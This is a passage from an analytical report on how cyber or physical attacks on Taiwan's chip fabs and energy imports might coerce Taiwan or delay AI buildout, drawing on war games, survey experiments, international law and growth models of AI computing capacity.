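Attacks on manufacturers did not reach the top three for coercive power or vulnerability. This is some evidence against fabs as a target, but the participants were bankers, who might be expected to worry more about banks. The energy option was also partly an attack on chipmaking, because the organisers said it would cause power cuts in science and industrial parks, where Taiwan's main fabs are.

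In ratings of whole scenarios, players gave the cyber options an average of 6.5 for coercive power. They gave 8.9 to a later scenario in which China combined cyber and economic pressure with a 90-day military exercise that effectively closed the main ports. The difference is limited evidence that cyberattacks work better alongside naval pressure, because the organisers had written the scenarios to escalate and used these averages to check that the players had noticed.

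FDD was alarmed that many of China's moves crossed none of the American red lines that an invasion or blockade would cross. The American team found it easier to justify a response once China used its military openly. This finding supports FDD's recommendation that Washington prepare responses in advance, so it deserves some caution. It does fit the restraint that governments have usually shown after real cyberattacks.

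Chips did come up in the discussion, but as leverage for Taiwan. The China team was surprised that Taiwan made so little use of its semiconductor exports. It thought a public plan to slow or halt them, along with private messages, might make Beijing hesitate.

### Reaching the fabs through the power supply

Taiwan imports about 98% of its energy. It gets almost half of its electricity from liquefied natural gas (LNG) and another 30% from coal, and it can store only a few weeks' supply of LNG and a few months' supply of coal. Australia provides about 40% of the LNG and Qatar 30%, according to FDD's *10 Takeaways From Simulated Attacks on Taiwan’s Energy Sector* (2025).

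That article and a longer memo, *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan’s Energy Lifelines* (Singleton, Montgomery and Jensen, 2025), describe a two-day exercise in July 2025 about a Chinese campaign against these imports. The China team began by quietly persuading Qatar to delay deliveries, spreading rumours of blackouts and planting faults in the systems that control the grid. It later disrupted the unloading of LNG and pressured shipping companies and insurers.

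Singleton and colleagues estimate that Taiwan would lose 50% of its grid capacity if China cut off nearly all LNG deliveries. This is roughly LNG's share of electricity generation, so the estimate seems to assume that almost nothing would replace the gas. Taiwan's leaders would then have to choose between power for homes, schools and hospitals and power for industry, including TSMC and its smaller Taiwanese rival UMC.

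The Taiwan team prioritised electricity for the public over industry. In the scenario with the tightest supplies, it halved electricity generation, suspended most industrial use and expected to start shutting export industries by the seventh day. In another, it planned to cut industrial power by at least 5% at first if its coastguard could not bring enough fuel ships into port. The loss of chips therefore depends heavily on how many fuel ships reach port.

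The choice may also be less stark than the memo suggests. Taiwan could cut power to other factories before the fabs, and the American team gave priority to LNG for chipmaking. Some players thought Washington might negotiate those deliveries with Beijing and leave Taipei out. In that case the fabs might keep running while households lost power, which would be politically difficult for any Taiwanese government.

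An attacker who causes an energy shortage avoids several of the problems of attacking a fab from inside. The shortage affects every chip plant in Taiwan, including the packaging plants, and TSMC can't protect itself by dividing its networks. The attacker doesn't need to understand chipmaking or find a new way in after each repair. Everyone can also see the ships being delayed and work out what would end the shortage, so the attacker can use it to press a demand.

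A shutdown by Taiwan could also reduce output more than repeated hacking. Suppose Taiwan shuts a fab for 60 days, engineers have a week's notice and save all the wafers, and output then takes four weeks to recover. The fab would lose about 74 days of output, as much as in the earlier example of four week-long cyber stoppages in a year.

But most of this pressure would come from ships, insurers and fuel suppliers, and cyberattacks would mainly make the shortage worse. The pressure would also hurt everyone in Taiwan and be much harder to pass off as a technical fault than a cyberattack alone. The United States could oppose it with naval escorts, which the players thought feasible, but escorts can't remove an intruder from a network.

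The exercise also casts doubt on whether the 2024 finding about red lines applies to fabs. Participants expected a fall in chip production to be the turning point, and several thought it was likely to trigger wider intervention. Attacks on Taiwan's banks and cables mostly hurt Taiwan, while a chip shortage directly hurts American companies. A state that wants to keep the United States out therefore has a reason not to attack the fabs. The exercise could not test this, though, because the organisers decided in advance that the United States would intervene forcefully in one scenario and not in the other.

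This time the Taiwan team used the fabs as leverage, telling key customers that continued Chinese pressure could cause chip shortages. The China team thought it could portray this as "economic hostage-taking" and damage Taiwan's reputation as a reliable supplier.

Taiwanese players rated China's options as less coercive than foreign players did, and Taiwan as less vulnerable and more resilient. There was no right answer to compare the scores with, although Singleton and colleagues treat the Taiwanese ratings as a mistake. The Taiwanese group included experts on the island's energy system, and the foreign group included former officials. Some differences may also be due to chance. With at least 17 options and five scores for each, about four of the 85 comparisons would look statistically significant even if the groups thought alike. However, the differences mostly point the same way.

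The disagreement matters whichever group is right, because a Taiwanese government that thought it could cope would hold out longer but might also prepare less.

### Who plays and who writes the options

In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, ran an exercise with members of two US House committees. CSIS's *Red Kraken* says the members played the US government in a Taiwan crisis set in 2027, while an AI agent played the Chinese government. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

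Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets and won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. It then targeted the commercial software that schedules cargo, including AI tools that the American side had left undefended.

The agent could not have attacked a fab, because all ten targets were in transport and logistics. Its choices still suggest when a short disruption is worth causing. A three-day delay at a port could matter a lot if American forces had to cross the Pacific that week, but three lost days of chip production would hardly affect them. Even if fabs had been among the targets, an agent trained on past Chinese operations might have ignored them simply because those operations did.

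The political scientist Benjamin Jensen co-wrote the reports on FDD's energy exercise and on Red Kraken, and he presented the scenario at the 2024 exercise, so the three events are not independent evidence, although they used different players and rules.

Some exercises involve people close to real decisions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. Such players know how their governments work, but they also know that nobody will lose power, money or an election over their choices, so they may be bolder or more cautious than in a real crisis.

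### Sabotage in the race for advanced AI

Exercises about AI rivalry give more reason to expect aggression than exercises about banks and gas. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about the AI race in which governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. From running the game, its facilitators also got the impression that disrupting the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it and made the situation less stable, but they did not measure real supply chains.

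What a state expects to gain from AI seems to affect how it would respond. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise on how the American government should react to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

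RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) uses game theory to study the same rivalry. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The table illustrates this with invented scores, listing the American score first.

| | China holds back | China sabotages |
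|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by holding back. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by holding back. The United States does better by sabotaging in both cases, and so does China. Each side therefore ends up with 1, although both could have had 3 by holding back. In RAND's version, cooperation likewise produces the most economic growth, but both sides end up sabotaging each other.

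In theory, playing the game repeatedly can make cooperation possible, because a side that sabotages today can expect punishment tomorrow. If each side would answer sabotage with permanent sabotage, cooperation lasts as long as

$$\delta \geq \frac{T - R}{T - P}$$

where T is the score for sabotaging alone, R the score when both hold back, P the score when both sabotage, and δ how much a side values the next round compared with this one. With the scores above, δ has to be at least 1/3. If sabotaging alone brought a decisive lead in AI worth 10 points, δ would have to be at least 7/9, so both sides would need far more patience. RAND finds that repeated play, powerful new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike all make the rivalry less stable.

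These results depend on the payoffs, which may be different for attacks on fabs. If halting a fab also hurts the attacker, sabotaging alone might be worth 2 points instead of 4. Each side would then do better to hold back as long as the other did, and would sabotage only if it expected the other to. Promises and reassurance could then prevent an attack, which supports Mazarr's preference for mutual restraint over the threats of sabotage in the MAIM proposal.

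Such a model also assumes that sabotage works. In another RAND paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), Sulmeyer accepts that sabotage has mostly failed so far but, like Bahrami and colleagues, expects AI to relieve the shortage of human experts. If he is right, governments might soon consider sabotage more seriously.

Before retaliating, a government would also have to decide who had attacked it. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) found that attribution was central when participants played an American crisis committee facing a cyberattack. The participants prioritised analysing AI and cyber incidents quickly, making infrastructure more resilient and having a detailed response plan before the crisis.

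### Do people retaliate less for cyberattacks?

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of a single detail, which an exercise rarely can. Researchers randomly give people different versions of the same story and compare their answers. Kreps and Schneider (2019), in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*, asked members of the American public how their country should respond to an attack. They varied whether the attacker used cyber, conventional or nuclear means but kept the damage the same. People were much less willing to escalate after a cyberattack. They concluded that the public sees a threshold between cyber and other attacks that doesn't depend on the harm done.

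In later experiments, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, showed television news reports of attacks on infrastructure to 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Only cyberattacks that killed people produced strong support for military retaliation, and anger explained that support better than fear did. So the public may accept a violent response to a cyberattack if the consequences are severe enough.

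Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, varied the means of attack, the damage, and how certain the government was about who was responsible. Doubt about the attacker significantly reduced support for retaliation, partly because people thought it immoral to punish a country that might be innocent. Hedgecock and Sukin found no evidence that the amount of damage mattered, which is hard to reconcile with the effect of deaths in the earlier study. The two studies used different scenarios and different kinds of harm, so both results could be correct.

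The studies mostly suggest that a fab stoppage would probably produce little public demand for military action if it killed nobody and nobody could prove who caused it. None of them tested reactions to months of shortages, job losses and falling share prices, which might make people angry even without deaths. A government may also respond for reasons that voters don't share, such as protecting its lead in AI.

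War games with more expert players had similar results. Schneider reviewed games played at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016 and found that players rarely escalated in response to cyberattacks. But *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), a later study of 580 players, found that players with a way into an enemy's nuclear command systems could become overconfident and attack more aggressively. A state that believed it could switch off a rival's chip supply might do the same.

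### What the law would allow

International law sets several thresholds, and a victim's lawful responses depend on which of them an act crosses. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. Article 51 allows a state to defend itself by force against an armed attack. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, but the United States maintains that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence.

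The rule against intervention covers less violent acts. A state breaks it by coercing another over something the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as its foreign policy. The victim may then take countermeasures, which are proportionate acts short of force that would otherwise be illegal. It can always respond with unfriendly but lawful measures, such as expelling diplomats.

In one hypothetical case, an intruder disables a fab's scheduling computers, and the fab stops for three days and scraps a few hundred wafers. In a second hypothetical case, an intruder secretly spoils production for months, ruins 150,000 wafers worth about $3 billion and damages machines that take months to replace.

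| Threshold | Three-day stoppage | Months of damaged production |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited intervention | Probably, if the attacker uses it to force a change of policy | Probably, under the same condition |
| Use of force | Probably not | Probably, because of the damaged machines |
| Armed attack | Almost certainly not | Disputed |

In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen examine whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data China uses to develop AI. They conclude that most such operations would not amount to a use of force. They also argue that no rule makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, so a carefully limited operation might not break international law. They add that many people consider Stuxnet a use of force, though no state has said so.

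Corn and Jensen's argument applies fairly well to the three-day stoppage, but less well to months of damage, because corrupted data can leave every machine intact. It also puts a coercer in a worse legal position than a saboteur, because they consider an operation a prohibited intervention if it is meant to dictate the other state's decisions. An attacker who slows a rival's chip production without making a demand might stay within the law, but adding a demand would probably break it.

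Other lawyers and governments set stricter limits. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations, holds that remotely causing physical damage or a loss of function can violate a state's sovereignty even without a demand. Many governments agree that sovereignty is a rule that can be broken on its own, but Britain does not. On the stricter view, even the three-day stoppage could be unlawful.

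Some governments also give economic harm more weight. In 2019 the Netherlands said it could not rule out that a cyber operation with very serious financial or economic effects was a use of force. France said that year that a cyber operation causing considerable economic damage could be an armed attack. A country that lost months of chip production could cite these statements, though neither gives a figure for how much damage is enough.

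The relevant rules of international law mainly protect states, and Beijing would deny that they apply to Taiwan because it considers Taiwan part of China. Many lawyers reply that the ban on force also protects a territory that has governed itself behind a stable boundary for decades. This dispute would not arise if China attacked TSMC's plants in Arizona or Japan.

Taiwan's status matters less in American law. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 treats any attempt to determine the island's future by other than peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, as a matter of grave concern to the United States. It also requires the United States to maintain the capacity to resist coercion against Taiwan, but lets the president and Congress decide whether to use it.

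## Models of the delay to AI buildout

Disrupting a fab cuts the flow of new AI chips, but the stock already in data centres keeps running. The delay to the buildout therefore depends on how fast that stock was growing.

Suppose that installed computing power doubles every 12 months and that all production of AI chips stops for three months. Leaving aside for now the time a chip takes to get from the fab to the data centre, the stock stays level during the halt and is three months behind schedule when output resumes. If output then returns to the level it would have reached by that date without the halt, the lost chips are never replaced, but they become a smaller share of a growing total. The delay shrinks to about 1.4 months a year after output resumes, and to about 0.7 months after two years.

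The general formula is

$$\text{delay} = -T \times \log_2\left(1 - \frac{L}{C}\right)$$

where T is the doubling time, L is the computing power lost, and C is what would have been installed by that date without the halt. The logarithm gives the number of doublings by which the stock has fallen behind, and multiplying by T turns doublings into months. If the stock starts at 100 units, it should reach 119 after three months, so the halt costs 19 units, or 16% of C, and the delay is three months. A year later C is 238 units, the same 19 are 8% of it, and the delay is 1.4 months.

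The return to the old schedule is an important assumption. If the halt also interrupted the construction of new fabs, so that production restarted at its old level and grew from there, the three-month delay would be permanent. A cyberattack on a working fab would not necessarily stop construction of new ones, but it might occupy the engineers who were due to install machines in them.

### The current rate of growth

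Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. These additions grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 accelerator went on sale in large numbers.

These figures describe the flow; the stock has grown faster, because it was still small when the surge of 2023 began. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s sold. On that estimate, about 13 million of those arrived during the year. If 2.5 times as many arrive in 2026, the stock will grow about 2.7-fold. A November entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the annual growth of computing capacity at a similar 2.6-fold. A doubling time of nine months is therefore reasonable for the stock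 as well.

The table shows the formula's results for outages of different sizes, assuming that each outage affects the whole industry and that output returns to its old schedule afterwards.

| Outage | Doubling time | Delay when it ends | Delay a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All production for 3 months | 12 months | 3.0 months | 1.4 months |
| All production for 3 months | 9 months | 3.0 months | 1.1 months |
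| Half of production for 3 months | 9 months | 1.4 months | 0.5 months |
| A fifth of production for a year | 9 months | 1.7 months | 0.6 months |
| All production for a year | 9 months | 12.0 months | 3.6 months |

With faster growth, a halt removes a larger share of computing power but leaves a shorter delay a year later. If the stock doubles every nine months, the three-month halt leaves 21% less computing power at its end than there would have been without it, compared with 16% less in the first example, but later production makes up the loss sooner. If growth slowed until the stock doubled only every two years, the same halt would still leave a delay of 2.1 months a year later. Epoch AI has found some evidence that growth is slowing further, but it is not statistically significant, and buyers may only have been waiting for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

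For small outages, the delay to AI computing capacity when production resumes is about equal to the number of days of world AI chip output lost. It then shrinks by a factor of about 2.5 each year. In an earlier example, a fab lost 18.5 days of its own output to a week-long cyber stoppage, including recovery time and scrapped wafers. If that fab supplied a fifth of the world's AI chips, AI computing capacity would be 3.7 days behind when production resumed and about a day and a half behind a year later.

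Even repeated attacks would delay the buildout by a limited amount. If an attacker permanently held chip production at half its normal level, and production otherwise kept growing at the usual rate, the stock of chips would eventually settle at half of what it would have been without the attacks. Since the stock doubles every nine months, the buildout would then be nine months behind. A permanent loss of a fifth of production would delay it by about three months.

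### A model of physical strikes

A more detailed model, published in 2026, estimates how long physical attacks on AI hardware would delay a rival's progress towards superintelligence. It examines the threat behind the MAIM proposal and has four main inputs:

- the amount of computing power a developer would need to train an AI system that reached a given milestone, such as superintelligence
- a forecast by Romeo Dean of world growth in computing power
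- Epoch AI's data on how that power is divided between countries and sites, with China's share set at about 14% and assumed to fall to 9% by the time of the attack
- a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how extra computing power speeds up improvements in software.

The modeller then varies the share of chips destroyed, whether the attacker also hits the supply chain, whether it keeps attacking, and whether the victim gathers its surviving chips into one project.

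Destroying half to nine-tenths of a country's existing AI chips causes little delay, because so many new ones are on the way. Attacking the fabs and packaging plants instead produces a peak delay nearly ten times as long. The formula gives a similar result. If an attacker destroyed 90% of installed chips, computing power would immediately fall to its level of 30 months earlier. With production unharmed, the delay would shrink to less than six months after one year and about two months after two. If the attacker left the chips alone but stopped 90% of production for those two years, the delay would be 18 months at the end and still growing. The ratio between the two delays depends on the date chosen for the comparison.

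Attacking existing chips and factories together does not raise the peak delay much, but it keeps strikes effective for longer, because a country that has lost its chips needs new ones more. The longest delays occur when the attacker keeps destroying 90% of what the victim installs. The modeller suggests a rough range of one to five years for physical sabotage. No scenario produced a delay of more than three years when the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, because in the model, software is improving too fast by then for a chip shortage to hold it back for long.

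The victim can recover much of the lost time by concentrating its hardware. In the model, the government gives the leading AI company 90% of the country's surviving chips and 90% of all later ones. The company stops serving customers and uses all its chips for research. This almost cancels the effect of the combined attack on chips and factories. After a lighter attack on the supply chain alone, the leading company can end up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime.

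Epoch AI's ownership figures help explain such a large effect. OpenAI used only about 10–15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Suppose American companies controlled three-quarters of the total (an invented figure), and the government gave nine-tenths of that to OpenAI. Its computing power would rise more than fivefold, equal to over 20 months of growth at the current rate. The owners would be easy to find, since Epoch AI reports that five companies held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025.

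Making those chips work together would be harder, because they sit in many places and Google's and Amazon's chips need different software from Nvidia's. A government can also concentrate its chips only once, and the offset counts only if the attack caused the concentration. The modeller points out that the fears that lead to strikes also lead to nationalisation. If Washington would have taken over the chips anyway, the takeover does not offset the project's losses from the attack.

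### Why a cyber outage should do much less

In the strike model, an attack on the supply chain removes more than 90% of new chips for years because it destroys the factories. A cyber operation would leave the buildings, the staff and probably most of the machines in place. Publicly known cyber stoppages at chipmakers have lasted days to weeks, and none has stopped the whole industry. Even a complete worldwide halt of three months would leave progress only about one month behind a year later. A hacker would have to keep every AI chip plant idle for about a year to cause the shortest delay in the model's range, and most of that delay would disappear within another year if production then returned to schedule.

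The strike model also assumes that the victim keeps paying for new data centres after an attack, although the modeller expects missiles to deter private investors. The assumption is more likely to hold for a cyber outage, because a company that has lost a month of chip deliveries has little reason to cancel a data centre.

### How much software progress matters

The strike model measures delay in effective computing power, which is chip capacity multiplied by software efficiency. If a new training method needs half as much calculation for the same result, effective computing power doubles without any new chips.

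The length of a delay depends on what happens to software during a halt. Suppose chip capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and software efficiency grows threefold, a figure invented for this example. After a three-month halt, chip capacity is about 20% below schedule. If software kept improving at its usual rate, effective computing power (chip capacity multiplied by software efficiency) is only 1.4 months behind. If software progress also stopped, the delay is the full three months.

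The strike model falls between these cases. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and increasingly to run AI systems that help with the research, but each extra chip adds less than the one before. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* offers a rule of thumb for a rough check, equating a tenfold lead in computing power with a lead of one to two years. A shortfall of 21% is about a tenth of a tenfold gap on a logarithmic scale, so it would mean a delay of 1.2 to 2.4 months.

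China offers something closer to a real test of whether software progress depends heavily on a country's own chips, because export controls have kept its developers short of them for years. If it does, the gap between the best American and Chinese models should have widened, but Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* claims that it shrank from 12–14 months to two or three. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), however, finds that open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, trail the best closed ones by four months and that this gap has grown slightly since October 2025.

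Even the smaller gap would not show that software can advance without chips. Chinese developers can read published research and study American models, so they benefit from experiments others ran. A worldwide chip shortage would slow the others' experiments too, leaving no unaffected developer to copy from.

The strike model's results also depend on three other assumptions. The first is that AI systems will speed up AI research so much that better software soon makes up for missing hardware. Without that acceleration, progress would depend more on hardware and delays would last longer. The model also assumes that an improvement in efficiency helps small and large projects equally. Some improvements may help only at very large scale, in which case a project short of chips would also lose part of the gain from software. Finally, delays would be shorter if researchers need fewer chips for their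 experiments than the model assumes.

### From the wafer to the data centre

A halt at a fab takes months to affect AI users. Epoch AI estimates that the processor dies in an accelerator are made about 16 weeks before it ships and packaged about eight weeks before. Another three to six months can pass between the sale and when the chip starts work. A stoppage in a logic fab might therefore reduce new data-centre capacity only seven to ten months later, and a stoppage in packaging five to eight months later.

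The lag postpones the loss without reducing it, but gives buyers time to react. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and weeks by the end of that year. If the whole industry shortened its installation time by a month, it would bring a month's worth of chips into use early, enough to cancel the delay from a month's halt. It could do this only once, and companies that already install quickly have little time left to save.

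Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that between 12 and 16 million were running. Most of the rest were probably not a spare reserve, because they were on their way into servers or waiting for installation, and their owners had already counted on them.

True inventories are harder to measure. Nvidia and AMD hold raw materials, part-finished chips and finished products, but they don't publish enough detail to show how many weeks of AI chip production these would cover. Epoch AI assumes that Google and Amazon, which make chips mainly for themselves, use theirs immediately. Buyers can build large stockpiles if they have warning. In December 2024, just before new American controls closed the Chinese market, Samsung alone shipped an estimated seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI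 Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

Data-centre owners could make up for little of a chip shortage by postponing the retirement of old chips. If capacity doubles every nine months, chips installed more than four years ago make up only about 2.5% of the total. A chipmaker that made up lost wafers a year later, however, could use a better design and recover more computing power than it had lost. For example, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 65% more AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

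### Shortages that are already there

TSMC could shield AI firms from a large loss of output by cutting phone chips first. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production, while phones, PCs and other products took the rest. For example, if an outage cut advanced logic output from 100 wafers to 50 and AI firms paid enough to keep their 12, everyone else would get 38 wafers instead of 88, and AI chip production would not fall.

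In practice the exchange would be slower and less complete. Fabs can't turn a wafer half-processed for phone chips into accelerators, so they could reassign only new wafers, which take months to finish. AI's share of advanced logic has probably risen since 2025, and Rubin moves Nvidia's production to the 3-nanometre process, where Epoch AI expects capacity to become tighter.

The same four companies could not gain much packaging or high-bandwidth memory by outbidding other buyers, because they already took more than 90% of the supply in 2025. Epoch AI later estimated their share of packaging at 80–85%, after TSMC expanded. Packaging was the tightest step in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory then became the tightest, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

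A shortage of one component can reduce the effect of an outage in another. Suppose the industry has enough logic each month for 110 accelerators but only enough memory for 100, so it makes 100. If logic output falls by 5%, it can still make 100. If logic output falls by 20%, to 88, it loses 12 accelerators rather than 22. If logic production stops for a month, the memory makers keep working and build up a stock of 100 sets. When the fab restarts, the industry can use that stock to make 110 accelerators a month, so it catches up in ten months. An outage at a memory plant would do more harm, because memory is the scarcer component and any loss of it reduces accelerator output.

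Apple's latest phone chip is a real example of this. TechSpot's *Tsmc articles* reports that TSMC was holding about $1 billion of finished iPhone processors because Apple could not get enough memory to go with them. A short halt in production of the chip would not have delayed any phones.

A shortage of electricity could hide a chip outage in the same way. Suppose a company receives 100 accelerators a month but can power only 80 of them. After six months it has 120 in storage, enough to keep its installation teams busy for six weeks without a delivery. Stratechery reports that C.C. Wei told investors the industry was short of chips rather than power. If that holds for most data centres, few of them have accelerators in storage, and a chip outage would have its full effect on the buildout. The balance could change as chip production grows, and it surely differs between regions.

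Money might also come to limit the buildout. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, which takes most of the operating profits of the biggest cloud companies. If budgets rather than chip production limit the buildout, a company that can't buy chips during an outage can spend the money on them afterwards, provided chipmakers have capacity to sell.

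### Who would feel the shortage

The leading AI developers are better protected from a chip shortage than the industry as a whole. The five with the most computing power used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so in a shortage they could rent more from others. Anthropic has already rented all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. A developer with a fifth fewer chips than planned could also run its training for longer. A 90-day run would take about 112 days, a delay of three weeks.

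This protection may not last. Epoch AI calculates that the two leading developers would use about 80% of the world's AI chips within five years if they began with a fifth and kept growing a third faster than everyone else. They would then have few other users to take chips from, and a production halt would directly slow work on the most advanced systems. The largest training projects also rely on new chips gathered in one place. Epoch AI finds that the record for the most powerful single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A developer waiting for new chips to fill the next record site can't easily use older ones scattered across a continent instead.

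AI users would probably notice higher prices and tighter limits before any loss of service, because their requests run on chips that are already installed. But demand appears to be growing much faster than supply, and by May 2026 the hourly price of renting a chip had already risen about 30% that year. In a severe shortage, Epoch AI expects frontier models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper models, which improve quickly enough to soften the change. Capacity for agentic work, where a model carries out long tasks by itself, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Some of that gain probably comes with the new chips, so a production halt would interrupt it.

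Concentrating chips in one company would hurt these users far more than the outage itself. If the government gave the leading company nine-tenths of the country's chips and told it to stop serving customers, ordinary AI services would lose most of their capacity within weeks, even though no data centre was damaged.

An outage in Taiwan would affect only some of Chinese developers' sources of computing power. Huawei's production in China could continue, but imported accelerators would become scarcer. According to Epoch AI, trade records are consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips having been smuggled into China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. The smuggled accelerators may matter out of proportion to their number because they come with high-bandwidth memory attached, which China can no longer buy openly.

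China also has less computing capacity to fall back on. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. A Chinese company that lost its imported chips would have fewer other companies to rent from. An outage at SMIC, by contrast, would deprive Huawei of new chips while American developers lost almost none. Smuggled accelerators would also become more valuable to Chinese buyers.
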